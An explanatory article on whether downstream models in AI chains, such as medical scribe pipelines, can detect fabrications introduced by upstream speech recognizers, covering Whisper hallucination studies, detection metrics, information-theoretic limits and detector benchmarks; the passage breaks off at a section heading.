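# Whether downstream models can detect fabrications introduced by upstream models

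## How one model's output becomes another's input, and what counts as a fabrication

Many AI systems are chains of models, in which the text that one model writes becomes the input of the next. In medicine, for example, an AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it with a speech recognizer and uses a language model to draft the clinical note from the transcript. Further models may summarize the note, assign billing codes to it or rank how urgently the patient needs care. Any model in the chain can write something that nothing in its input supports. Researchers have begun to ask whether a later (downstream) model can detect that an earlier (upstream) model has done this, when the later model cannot go back to the recording, the original document or the patient.

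Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, mixed background noise into recordings of medical interviews and compared the resulting transcripts with those of the clean audio. In one clean recording, the patient mentions a "dull ache in my right ankle". The transcript of the noisy version still mentions the ankle but adds two sentences: "Have you noticed blood in your stool at all? I take Metformin." Metformin is a drug for type 2 diabetes. Jiang and colleagues call this addition a "background hallucination". The consultations were simulated, so no patient was harmed. The recordings come from *A dataset of simulated patient-physician medical interviews*, which Fareez, Parikh and colleagues (2022) released for research and teaching.

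Jiang and colleagues do not trace the sentence further, beyond a general warning that such insertions put unsupported symptoms and drugs into the note and can raise the triage level. In a hypothetical continuation, the note writer lists metformin under current medications. It also receives an unanswered question about blood in the stool and may well record the bleeding as a complaint. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how AI scribes work, warns that a clinician's question can end up in the note as the patient's statement. A summarizer then shortens "ankle pain, takes metformin" to "diabetic patient with ankle pain", which is a guess, since doctors prescribe metformin for other conditions too. A billing model adds a code for type 2 diabetes, and a triage model combines diabetes with rectal bleeding and moves the patient up the queue. Without any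 obvious malfunction in these later models, the word "Metformin" may have disappeared by this point, leaving a diagnosis that nobody stated and that even the faulty transcript did not contain.

### Why both kinds of model write what their input does not support

In the common encoder-decoder design, a speech recognizer's encoder turns the sound wave into a series of numerical features. Its decoder then writes the transcript piece by piece, choosing each word partly from those features and partly from the words it has already written. Using earlier words helps the decoder choose between "two" and "too", but it can also lead to fabrications. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) describes the decoder of Whisper, the OpenAI recognizer in the ankle experiment, as a language model conditioned on audio. When the sound is weak or absent, the decoder falls back on language patterns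 learned in training and writes a fluent sentence. It has no token for silence, so its only alternative is to stop, which it does unreliably. The model card for OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3-turbo* offers much the same explanation as a hypothesis and advises against using the model in high-risk decisions.

Experiments that withhold audio from the decoder broadly fit this account. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tested speech recognizers with 30% of the audio masked. Wav2Vec2, which contains no language model, mostly inserted phonetic garble. Whisper-small made 51,797 insertions, 86% of which were repetition loops. A recognizer built on the Qwen3 language model made only 1,353, mainly words that completed a sentence's grammar or replaced its content. These are harder to spot in a transcript than a phrase repeated hundreds of times. Granite-Speech also has a full language model but looped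 much as Whisper did, so having one does not guarantee fluent errors.

Losing contact with the audio is apparently not enough to make an automatic speech recognition (ASR) system produce a fluent fabrication. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) disabled individual components of two recognizers and had a language model judge 354 of the outputs. The most damaging interventions left the transcripts almost unrelated to the speech, but the failures were garbled text and loops, and none was a fluent fabrication. Both recognizers belong to designs with a small internal language model or none, so the result is consistent with the idea that fluent fabrication requires a strong language model as well as weak audio. Newer recognizers increasingly have both. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*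 (2026) covers designs that join a speech encoder to a full language model, and attempts to reduce their over-reliance on language patterns.

The note writer has no audio, only a transcript and some formatting instructions, and it predicts a plausible continuation of them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the way developers train and test such models favors guessing, because most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". They also prove that a model generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements if used to sort valid ones from errors. For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, the misclassification rate is bound to be high. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of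 training should invent answers for at least a fifth of birthdays.

A patient's name, like a birthday, can't be inferred from general knowledge. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes and found some that supplied a name where the recording was inaudible. One gave the patient's name as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

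### What counts as a fabrication

A fabrication is content in a model's output that nothing in the model's source supports. The source is whatever the model was working from, such as audio, a text in another language or a filed record. Researchers more often write "hallucination", but they define it differently. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods in general, including answers that contradict the user's prompt, and *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on AI scribes, notes that some studies also count omissions and clinical inconsistencies. A fabrication can be true. The ankle patient might happen to take metformin, but the sentence in the transcript saying so would still be a fabrication because nothing in the audio supports it.

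Other errors can look the same as fabrications in the finished text but relate differently to the source. In a *mishearing*, the model replaces a word in the source with a similar-sounding one. Fox and colleagues audited a note in which the skin emollient Cetraben became cetirizine, an antihistamine. An *omission* leaves out something in the source, as when a clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis and the note recorded no diagnosis. A *distortion* keeps the topic but changes the content; one of Jiang and colleagues' noisy transcripts turned two hours of intense pain into two days. *Misattributed speech* is real speech assigned to the wrong person. Clinicians in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reported a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant status to the patient. Fabrications are a minority of errors. Fox and colleagues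 classed 29.3% of their 618 verified findings as additions, 33.5% as wrong output and 23.1% as omissions.

Hallucinations are harder to tell from mishearings than the definitions imply. In *HALAS*, a dataset of recognizer errors that human annotators marked by ear, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) define a hallucination as text with "no phonetic correspondence" to the audio. Sayed and colleagues instead asked a language model whether the text was fluent and substantially off-topic. In one of their positive cases, the speaker is talking about birds that "still look like a dinosaur", and the transcript has "look like a diamond sword". The two phrases sound rather alike, so under the phonetic rule this could easily pass for a mishearing.

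The strictness of the reviewer matters at least as much. Fox and colleagues had models review the same 1,295 candidate errors under a strict instruction and a lenient one, with everything else unchanged. The models upheld 9.3% of the candidates under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. These were errors of every kind, not only fabrications, but a fabrication rate likewise means little unless the reader knows what standard the reviewer applied.

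Even the Metformin sentence leaves some doubt. Some of the noise in the experiment was other people's speech, and a recognizer that transcribes a background voice has not invented anything. That explanation seems unlikely here because the added speech came from *MUSAN* (2015), whose speech recordings are audiobooks and US government hearings, and neither is likely to include a question about someone's stool. It is harder to rule out a displaced fragment of the same interview, since Jiang and colleagues print only the one line and do not say which noise was added. Their label still seems the most reasonable reading.

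### A faithful note of a false transcript

The recognizer fabricated "I take Metformin," which is not in the audio, but a note that lists metformin is accurate to the transcript. The note writer works from the transcript and the summarizer works from the note, so each can reproduce its source without error and still pass on the falsehood.

Some safeguards check only the last step, from transcript to note. Jiang and colleagues instructed their note writer to support safety-critical statements with verbatim quotations from the transcript, and they also tried a filter that discards any quotation that isn't an exact match. Such a filter can remove what the note writer fabricates, but not what the recognizer fabricated earlier. If the recognizer added "I take Metformin" to the transcript, a note quoting those words would pass.

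Whether a downstream model can detect the recognizer's fabrications depends on what it receives. In the simplest setup, it receives only text. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes sequential multi-agent pipelines this way. Language models with different roles run in a chain, and each gets the previous model's text without confidence scores, provenance or source documents. Text-only detection means judging from that text and the model's own knowledge alone. The ankle transcript contains a few clues a model could use for this, since the question about stool interrupts a complaint about a joint and the reply does not answer the question.

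The text sometimes comes with side information, meaning anything else that depends on the source, such as confidence scores, word timings, alternative transcripts or a link to the audio. If a timestamp placed "I take Metformin" in a stretch without speech, that would be evidence of a fabrication that the words alone could not provide. Whisper computes some of this information, including an estimate of the probability that a segment contains no speech. But Zolkepli points out that vLLM, software that runs models in production, has no setting for acting on it.

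A model with access to the source can check for fabrications by comparing the text with it. The two models that checked Fox and colleagues' candidate errors each read the full note beside the full transcript of the consultation. In the ankle case, the equivalent would be to play the recording. A reader with the audio or good side information can sometimes tell when a speech recognizer has written a plausible sentence over silence, so Zolkepli's remark that "nothing downstream can tell the difference" is too strong. It may be close to true for a reader with only the text, but experiments are needed to establish how close.

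### Flagging, dropping and repeating

A downstream model can flag a fabrication, silently drop it, or repeat it, perhaps in altered form, such as when a fabricated mention of metformin becomes a diagnosis of diabetes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of repeating and dropping. The researchers recorded scripted consultations in which a human interpreter made deliberate errors, then played the recordings to two commercial scribes. When the interpreter turned "three months ago" into "more than three months ago", both scribes wrote the longer duration into the note. When the interpreter added "a little lemon" to a clinician's advice about honey and a humidifier, both notes left out the lemon. The recordings also included the original speech, so the study did not test detection from text alone.

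The lemon example shows why a dropped fabrication is hard to interpret. The scribes may have drawn on the clinician's own words, or they may have trimmed a minor detail as any summary does. Either way, the person reading the note never learns that something went wrong upstream, and the same trimming applied to a true sentence is an omission. A dropped fabrication counts as a success under the propagation rate, which is the share of upstream errors that reappear downstream, but as a miss under a measure of detection. A system could therefore have a low propagation rate without detecting any fabrications.

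The measures of detection all come from one table of counts. Suppose a detector reads 1,000 sentences, 50 of them fabricated (invented numbers, for illustration):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of fabrications flagged, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 40 of 100, or 40%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound sentences wrongly flagged, 60 of 950, or about 6%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 53%. Many detectors produce a score rather than a yes or no. Researchers often evaluate these with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen fabricated item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. The AUC is 50% for random guessing and 100% for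 a perfect ranking.

Models with similar F1 scores can differ widely in how many hallucinations they catch and how often their flags are correct. Barański and colleagues gave two language models the correct text alongside each transcript and asked them to find the hallucinations. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash had nearly equal F1 scores, 40.7% and 41.6%. GPT-4o mini caught 62.6% of the hallucinations, but only 30.1% of its flags were correct. Gemini caught 35.7%, and half its flags were correct. A hospital that wants to miss as few hallucinations as possible would prefer GPT-4o mini, while one whose clinicians ignore alerts when too many are false would prefer Gemini.

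Precision also depends on how rare fabrications are. If only 5 of the 1,000 sentences were fabricated, a detector with the same recall and false-alarm rate would raise about 63 false alarms and 4 correct flags, so its precision would fall from 40% to 6%. Barański and colleagues deliberately collected audio on which recognizers disagreed, so 22.6% of their test items contain a hallucination. The same detectors would have lower precision on ordinary recordings, where hallucinations are likely much rarer.

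## How much the text alone can reveal

There is a simple argument that text-only detection cannot work. The downstream model's only information about the source is the text. A good fabrication follows the same distribution as true text, meaning that it appears as often, in the same contexts and in the same words, as a faithful sentence would. The downstream model can therefore do no better than the base rate at telling them apart. If the upstream model fabricates 1% of its sentences, every sentence has a 1% chance of being fabricated, whatever its wording.

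If a recognizer invented the sentence "I take Metformin" exactly as often and in exactly the same contexts as real patients say it, no reader, however intelligent, could detect the fabrication from the text alone. But perfect imitation is a very strong assumption, and real fabrications often fall short of it. Statistical decision theory gives a quite precise account of how much a reader can detect when the imitation is imperfect.

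### The best possible reader

Let x be a passage of text. Write p(x) for the probability that a faithful passage reads x, q(x) for the probability that a fabricated passage reads x, and π for the base rate, the share of all passages that are fabricated. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a passage reading x is fabricated:

P(fabricated | x) = πq(x) / (πq(x) + (1 − π)p(x))

The passage affects the answer only through the likelihood ratio, q(x)/p(x). If the ratio is 1, the formula reduces to π, which is the impossibility argument. If the passage is three times as common among fabrications as in faithful text and π is 1%, the probability rises to about 2.9%. Certainty that the passage is fabricated would require p(x) = 0, meaning that no faithful text could contain it. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, applies the same formula to essays that a student or an AI might have written,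 and calls a zero probability of human authorship "an audacious claim" for ordinary prose. Claiming that no patient could have said the Metformin sentence would be just as audacious.

To see how well a detector can do over many passages, think of it as a set of passages that it flags. Its recall is the probability that q assigns to that set, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that p assigns to it. The total variation distance, TV(p, q), is the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q assign to any set of passages. So for every detector, however large the model behind it,

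recall − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(p, q)

The distance also equals half the sum of |p(x) − q(x)| over all passages. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no passage can occur under both. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that a likelihood-ratio detector, which flags every passage for which q(x) is larger than p(x), reaches the bound. A better algorithm or more training data can bring a real detector closer to this one, but no detector that reads only the same text can outperform it.

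Suppose a reader can notice only whether a passage is out of place, like the question about stool in a conversation about an ankle. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 60% of fabricated passages are out of place, and so are 5% of faithful ones, because real patients sometimes change the subject. The total variation distance for this clue is then 0.55. The best detector using only this clue flags every out-of-place passage, with a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. A more perceptive reader might notice other clues and do better, up to the limit set by the full text.

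### What a flag is worth when fabrications are rare

If 1% of 10,000 passages are fabricated, a detector that flags 60% of fabrications and 5% of sound passages will flag 60 fabrications and 495 sound passages. Its precision is 60 out of 555, or about 11%.

Higher recall barely improves precision. Schnell calculates that a detector with 95% recall and the same false-alarm rate would have a precision of only about 16% at this 1% base rate. The detector of out-of-place passages would need to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.6% for half of its flags to be correct.

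Precision of 11% is useful when someone has limited time to check passages against the audio. Checking the 555 flagged passages would turn up 60 fabrications, compared with five or six in a random sample of the same size. A downstream model without the audio can't check them. If it deleted every flagged passage, it would remove 495 true passages along with the 60 fabrications, and another 40 fabrications would remain.

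### What carries over from detecting AI-written text

The theory of AI-text detection has a closely related bound. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, asked how well any detector could tell AI-written text from human-written text. They proved that

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

where TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. The proof is short. Recall can be no higher than the false-alarm rate plus TV, and no higher than 1. The AUC is the area under the curve of recall against false-alarm rate, so it cannot exceed the area under that ceiling, which works out to the formula. A distance of 0.2 caps the AUC at 68%. A detector with recall above 90% and false alarms below 1% needs a distance of more than 0.89.

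The formula gives an upper bound on AUC, and the best detector may fall well below it. Sadasivan and colleagues show that some pairs of distributions reach the bound. In the example of out-of-place passages, a distance of 0.55 gives a bound of about 90%, but the best achievable AUC is 77.5% because a single yes-or-no clue leaves many ties.

The inequality holds for any two distributions, so it also applies to faithful and fabricated passages. The pessimistic argument that Sadasivan and colleagues base on it doesn't transfer so easily. They argue that better language models imitate human writing more closely, which shrinks the distance between human and model text and makes detection harder. As evidence, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with the web text it was meant to imitate. There are far too many possible texts to estimate the distance directly,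 so they first sorted the vocabulary into five groups of tokens. The estimated distance fell as the models grew.

In a chain, the same upstream model writes both the faithful passages and the fabricated ones. Both share any machine-like style, so neither a detector of AI writing nor a watermark on all the model's output would help tell them apart. That leaves only content and context to judge by, which probably makes the problem harder than spotting AI essays. It is easier in one respect, because nobody is trying to hide a speech recognizer's mistakes, whereas Sadasivan and colleagues were concerned with people who paraphrase text to evade a detector. Fabrications may well become more like faithful text as recognizers acquire stronger language models. The grammatical insertions of the Qwen3-based recognizer suggest this, but the GPT-2 measurements do not test it.

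### Why a later model cannot recover a lost clue

So far the reader has had the text in which the fabrication first appeared. A summarizer or billing model reads a later version. Let F stand for whether the recognizer fabricated something, X for the transcript and Y for the note. If the note writer works only from the transcript, these form a Markov chain, F → X → Y, which means that for anyone who already has X, Y adds no information about F. The data processing inequality then states that

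I(F; Y) ≤ I(F; X)

where I is mutual information, a measure in bits of how much one variable reveals about another. The total variation distance obeys the same rule and cannot grow when a model rewrites the text. This is easy to see, because anyone holding the transcript could write the note from it in the same way and then apply whatever detector works on notes. A detector for notes is therefore also a detector for transcripts.

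The best possible reader of a summary therefore can't detect fabrications better than the best possible reader of the note, who can't do better than the best possible reader of the transcript. They can do equally well only if the rewriting preserves everything that bears on whether the passage was fabricated. In the ankle transcript, one clue is that "I take Metformin" follows a question it doesn't answer. A note writer that lists the drug under current medications erases that clue. Singh and Pawar measured how fast errors become unrecoverable along such a chain.

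The inequality applies only when the summarizer's information about the patient comes entirely from the upstream model's text, and real systems sometimes break this condition. If the summarizer also receives the patient's pharmacy record, it has a second source of information about the patient, and the inequality no longer limits what it can detect. General medical knowledge doesn't remove the limit, because it helps a model judge which passages are suspicious but contains nothing about this patient.

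The inequality also applies to ideal readers, who miss nothing, whereas actual models miss a great deal. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an opponent's coded messages that have been intercepted. In the classical theory, decrypting them adds no information about the opponent's plans, but a reader with limited computing power can use only the decrypted version. Similarly, a note writer could occasionally make a mismatch easier to see by listing metformin beside a medical history with no diabetes. A weak model might notice the mismatch there after overlooking it in twenty minutes of dialogue. So a real downstream model may do better with the note than with the transcript, although an ideal one could not.

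### How good the imitations are, and how good the readers

The argument for impossibility requires fabrications that imitate true text perfectly. Some are obviously poor imitations, such as the stock phrases that speech recognizers repeat over silence. Others are much better. *PARALLAX* (2026) compared the probabilities that language models assigned to the words of hallucinated answers and of well-grounded ones. These probabilities separated the two little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 0.51 on RAGTruth, where the answers should rest on supplied documents. But word probability is only one property of a text, so this result does not mean that p and q are the same.

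How good an imitation is also depends on how much of the text the reader sees. The Metformin sentence is nearly perfect when read alone but much less convincing within the whole transcript. Schnell points out that extending a passage can never lower the upper limit on detection, though it may not raise it.

Faithful text also varies, which makes fabrications harder to detect. No single distribution p describes what all patients say. Someone with dementia, or someone speaking a second language, may produce far more passages that look out of place than the average patient does. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate overall could have a rate several times higher for them. AI-text detectors have shown a similar problem. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native writers and found an average false-alarm rate of 61.3%.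 A later study by another group, with detectors built for one particular exam, found no such bias, so the problem is not inevitable. Still, a false-alarm rate measured in one clinic may not hold in another.

A real reader also has to estimate p and q, and its knowledge is limited even on subjects it has studied. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) analyze a model that must recognize a set of arbitrary facts, such as the ISBNs of books, among a vastly larger number of plausible falsehoods. They prove that the memory required per fact depends on how sharply the model's confidence scores separate facts from falsehoods. A model that accepts every fact and wrongly accepts a share ε of falsehoods needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per fact, which is about 6.6 bits when ε is 1% and 10 bits when it is 0.1%. If the model has less memory than it needs, its best strategy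 under the usual training objective is to give some falsehoods the same high confidence as facts, and no threshold on the scores can then separate those falsehoods from the facts.

Guo and Li's theorem therefore limits readers even when the relevant fact was in their training data. More memory or access to a reference work relaxes this limit. Neither would help with the ankle patient's medication, which was never in the training data or any reference work.

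### Learning from correct examples and from labeled errors

A detector that does not already know what true statements look like has to learn from examples. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study which examples it needs, using a framework that Gold introduced in the 1960s to study language learning. They treat the set of all true statements as a "language" K. The detector has a list of candidate languages, each representing a way the world might be, but does not know which one is K. It receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the model under test would produce a given statement. After each example, it guesses whether the model ever produces anything outside K. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

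Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed exactly when true statements alone are enough to identify K. That condition rarely holds, because true examples can never rule out a candidate language that is too large. They can rule out one that is too small, since a statement it lacks will eventually appear.

For a simple case, suppose the candidates are "all whole numbers" and, for each n, "the numbers up to n", and that the model under test can produce any whole number. A detector that has seen only the numbers up to 100, over and over, can't know whether 101 is false or has merely not come up yet. If it decides that the model hallucinates, the next example may be 101, and the same thing can happen again at every later number. If it never decides so, it is wrong whenever the truth stops at 100. (The paper's own illustration, in which each language is the multiples of some number,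 is actually an easy case, because the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually identifies the language. The theorem does not depend on it.)

The proof converts each task into the other. A detector that can identify K only has to check whether each of the model's outputs is in K. Conversely, someone with a working hallucination detector can identify K by running the detector on each candidate language as if that language were a model's output. They reject candidates that lack an observed example, and the detector flags those that are too large. The first candidate to pass both checks is K.

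Detection becomes possible when the detector is also given labeled errors. Suppose it receives every possible statement in turn, marked true or false. It then needs only to check whether the model would produce any statement marked false. If such a statement exists, the detector will reach it after a finite number of statements. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every countable collection of languages, but they leave open how many labeled errors a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong.

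A chain of models differs from this setting in ways that matter for both results. Karbasi and colleagues' detector can query a model indefinitely to decide whether it ever errs, whereas a downstream model must judge a single text. Their set of true statements, K, is fixed, but the facts in a chain change with every patient, so "I take Metformin" can be true of one patient and false of another. They also define hallucination as falsehood, so a fabrication that happens to be true would not count.

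Karbasi and colleagues suggest that real detection must be even harder, since most of their simplifications favor the detector. This seems only partly right, because their standard of success is also stricter than anyone needs in practice. A detector that never converges in the worst case might still be right about most passages.

The value of labels probably does carry over. From correct transcripts alone, a detector can learn only p, the distribution of faithful text. It can then flag whatever is improbable, which includes every rare disease and unusual remark. If the transcripts have their fabrications marked, as in HALAS, the detector can also learn q and estimate the likelihood ratio. That brings it closer to the best possible reader, but it doesn't change the total variation bound, and labels on old transcripts don't reveal which drugs the current patient takes.

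Later theorems have not extended this framework to a chain of models. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) allows a model to keep making errors forever at a limited rate, and proves that for every rate there are collections of languages that a generator can handle at that rate but no lower. These results concern generating text, not detecting errors in it. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an argument from computability that reduces a model's detection of its own hallucinations to the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every input. Such a result does not rule out a detector that is right most of the time.

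### An unreliable model is easier to identify than a false sentence

It is statistically easier to tell whether a model is unreliable than whether one sentence is false, because a detector can use many samples. Chakraborty and colleagues, writing partly in reply to Sadasivan and colleagues, make the accumulation of evidence their main point about detecting AI text. If the total variation distance between human and AI text is 0.1, no detector can exceed an AUC of about 60% on a single sample. But if a detector has n independent samples from the same source, the distance between a human collection and an AI collection approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The number of samples needed is on the order of 1/δ², where δ is the distance for one sample, so halving δ roughly quadruples the number.

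In the example of out-of-place passages, a recognizer that never fabricates produces them 5% of the time, and one that fabricates 1% of its passages produces them 5.55% of the time. In 1,000 passages, that is about 50 against 55 or 56. Chance alone moves the count by about 7 either way, so nobody could tell the two recognizers apart. In 100,000 passages, it is 5,000 against 5,550, and chance moves the count by only about 70, so the difference is unmistakable. The total variation distance δ between the two recognizers is 0.0055 per passage, so 1/δ² is roughly 33,000, which falls between these two sample sizes.

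Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in a document are correlated, and that large numbers of samples are often unavailable, since a teacher can't ask a student to write dozens of essays. Sample size is less of a problem for a speech recognizer that transcribes thousands of consultations, but correlation is still a problem because a bad microphone can spoil a whole afternoon's recordings. As a result, 100,000 passages may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones. The comparison also depends on knowing that 5% is the normal rate for these patients. If a clinic's patients go off topic slightly more often than average, its transcripts would look exactly like those from a faulty recognizer.

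A downstream model that reads one transcript at a time and keeps no record cannot use this evidence, because someone has to collect the counts across transcripts. Even when the counts prove that the recognizer fabricates 1% of its passages, a passage that the detector flags has only an 11% chance of being fabricated.

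## Detecting words a speech recognizer invented from the transcript alone

Researchers have collected thousands of fabrications produced by speech recognizers, so they can measure directly how much these differ from faithful text. Many are stock phrases that recur constantly, which should help with detection, but the most common ones are hard to spot because people also really say them.

### What recognizers invent, and how often

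*Careless Whisper*, published by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues in 2024, gives the best-known count of fabrications by a speech recognizer. The researchers ran 13,140 recordings, each about a sentence long, through OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers transcribed each recording twice, expecting fabricated text to differ between runs and real speech to come out much the same, and then checked the mismatches by hand. They confirmed fabrications in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. Some of these had fabrications in both runs, so there were 312 faulty transcripts in all, and 38% of those contained harmful content, such as violence, a made-up health condition or a link to a website. The true rate was probably higher, because the method misses any fabrication that came out the same both times.

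Some of these fabrications are obvious from the text. One speaker retold Cinderella, and the transcript ends with thanks to viewers for watching "and Electric Unicorn". Others are much harder to notice. When a speaker described a girl calling her father to get Fluffy down from a tree, the recognizer added "That's my daughter", which a reader has little reason to doubt.

Whisper had improved by December 2023, when Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 recordings and only 12 still produced fabrications. Chance is very unlikely to explain the drop, because the same recordings had produced fabrications in 312 of 374 earlier transcripts. OpenAI has since reported that a newer transcription model produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 in an internal test with background noise and silence.

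The fabrication rate also depends heavily on the audio. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to compare the output of 20 recognizers with correct transcripts. Whisper large-v3 fabricated in 0.3% of audiobook clips but in 4.5% of clips from medical dialogues, and another recognizer reached 27.4% on the same dialogues. These rates are rough. On a set of difficult cases, GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator 60% of the time, and two human annotators agreed with each other 71% of the time.

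All seven speech recognizers in HALAS, the dataset of hallucinations that Barański and colleagues released in June 2026, fabricate, including those from two families other than Whisper. Koenecke and colleagues had concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI, because they found no comparable fabrications when they ran the 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon and other companies. But they had selected those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favored its competitors.

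To build HALAS, Barański and colleagues ran the seven recognizers on 57,390 segments of corporate earnings calls and selected the segments where the transcripts disagreed most. Two annotators listened to each of these, and a third settled any disagreements between them. The best recognizer hallucinated in 21.4% of the resulting 3,611 clips, and the worst in 43.8%. These rates don't apply to ordinary speech, because the clips were chosen for transcript disagreement.

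In HALAS, a recognizer's ten most common invented phrases account for 55% of its hallucinations on average, and its thirty most common for 75%. For Nvidia's Parakeet, the top ten account for 83%. Thirteen phrases, including "you", "okay", "thank you" and "but", appear in all seven recognizers' lists of common phrases. Most of these would do little harm in a transcript, but for at least six of the seven recognizers, GPT-4o mini rated more than a quarter of all hallucinations as severe distortions of meaning.

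*Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) describes how recognizers built on large language models can also fail by translating speech they should transcribe, or by carrying out a spoken instruction instead of writing it down.

### Looking up stock phrases

If a recognizer keeps inventing the same phrases, a detector can check the transcript against a list of them. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński et al., 2025) compiled such a list by running Whisper on 301,317 recordings without speech, such as animal noises, machinery and silence. Whisper produced text for 40.3% of the recordings, all of it fabricated because there was no speech to transcribe. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of the fabrications and "thanks for watching" another 10.3%, probably because Whisper learned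 from the subtitles of online videos.

The raw list would be a poor detector because it would delete every real "thank you". So the researchers kept only phrases that occurred more than four times and had a log probability below −10 under a simple statistical model of English. This filter is a crude version of the likelihood ratio, since it selects phrases that are common among fabrications and rare in ordinary text. It keeps "thanks for watching", which has a log probability of −13.3, but drops "thank you", the most frequent fabrication, which has −9.2. It also drops fabrications that occurred only once, which made up about a third of the total.

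The researchers tested the list on recordings of speech with noise added before or after it. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words actually spoken. It can exceed 100% when a recognizer adds a lot of text. Deleting the listed phrases and any repetition loops cut the error rate from 104.8% to 17.1%. Much of this reduction may have come from removing the loops, which were present in about 71% of the fabrications detected before the cleanup. A program that removed non-speech audio before transcription did better, with an error rate of 8.0%, or 6.5% when combined with the text cleanup.

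The right list of phrases to delete from a transcript depends on the setting. Barański and colleagues suggest that someone transcribing a physician could safely delete any text beginning "subtitles by". The same rule would remove real speech from the transcripts of a video archive.

### What the correct transcript adds

Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) measured text-only detection most directly in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*. They tested whether several detectors could tell if each Whisper large v3 transcript of the HALAS clips contained a hallucination. Only some of the detectors were also given the correct transcript.

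One detector was a classifier built with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. With the correct transcript, it could use measures such as the number of differing characters and the similarity in meaning between the two texts. The other was Gemini 3.0 Flash, a language model. Its best prompt explained the difference between hallucinations and mishearings, listed Whisper's usual stock phrases and gave ten labeled examples. The F1 scores of both detectors fell sharply without the correct transcript:

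| Detector | Available information | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost classifier | Transcript and correct transcript | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Transcript and correct transcript | 58.7% |
| XGBoost classifier | Transcript, clip length and a measure of fit to the audio | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Transcript only | 32.8% |
| Simple classifier | Whisper's own confidence values | 23.6% |
| Neural network | Whisper's internal states | 62.1% |

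Even the 37.7% result relied on more than the transcript. The classifier's strongest single cue was the number of characters per second (AUC 68.2%), which requires the length of the clip as well as the text. A full sentence in a half-second clip is suspicious because people can say only so much in a second. The cue should fail when a recognizer fills a long pause with invented words, because the pause leaves enough time for them.

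Perplexity was almost as good a cue, with an AUC of 66.0%, and it needs only the text. It measures how poorly a language model, in this case GPT-2, predicts each word from the words before it. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Text that doesn't fit together tends to have a high perplexity. But fluent fabrications are easy to predict, and real speech is full of false starts and unfamiliar names, which are hard to predict. Across all seven recognizers in HALAS, the AUC of perplexity was no higher than 62%.

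Stock phrases show most clearly how much the correct transcript helps a detector. Jasiński and colleagues built one detector that flags a clip if the recognizer's output contains a known stock phrase that is absent from the correct transcript. Its AUC was 77.6%. A second version flags the phrase wherever it appears, so it cannot tell when somebody actually said it. Its AUC was only 53.8%, barely better than guessing.

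### How good is an F1 of 33%?

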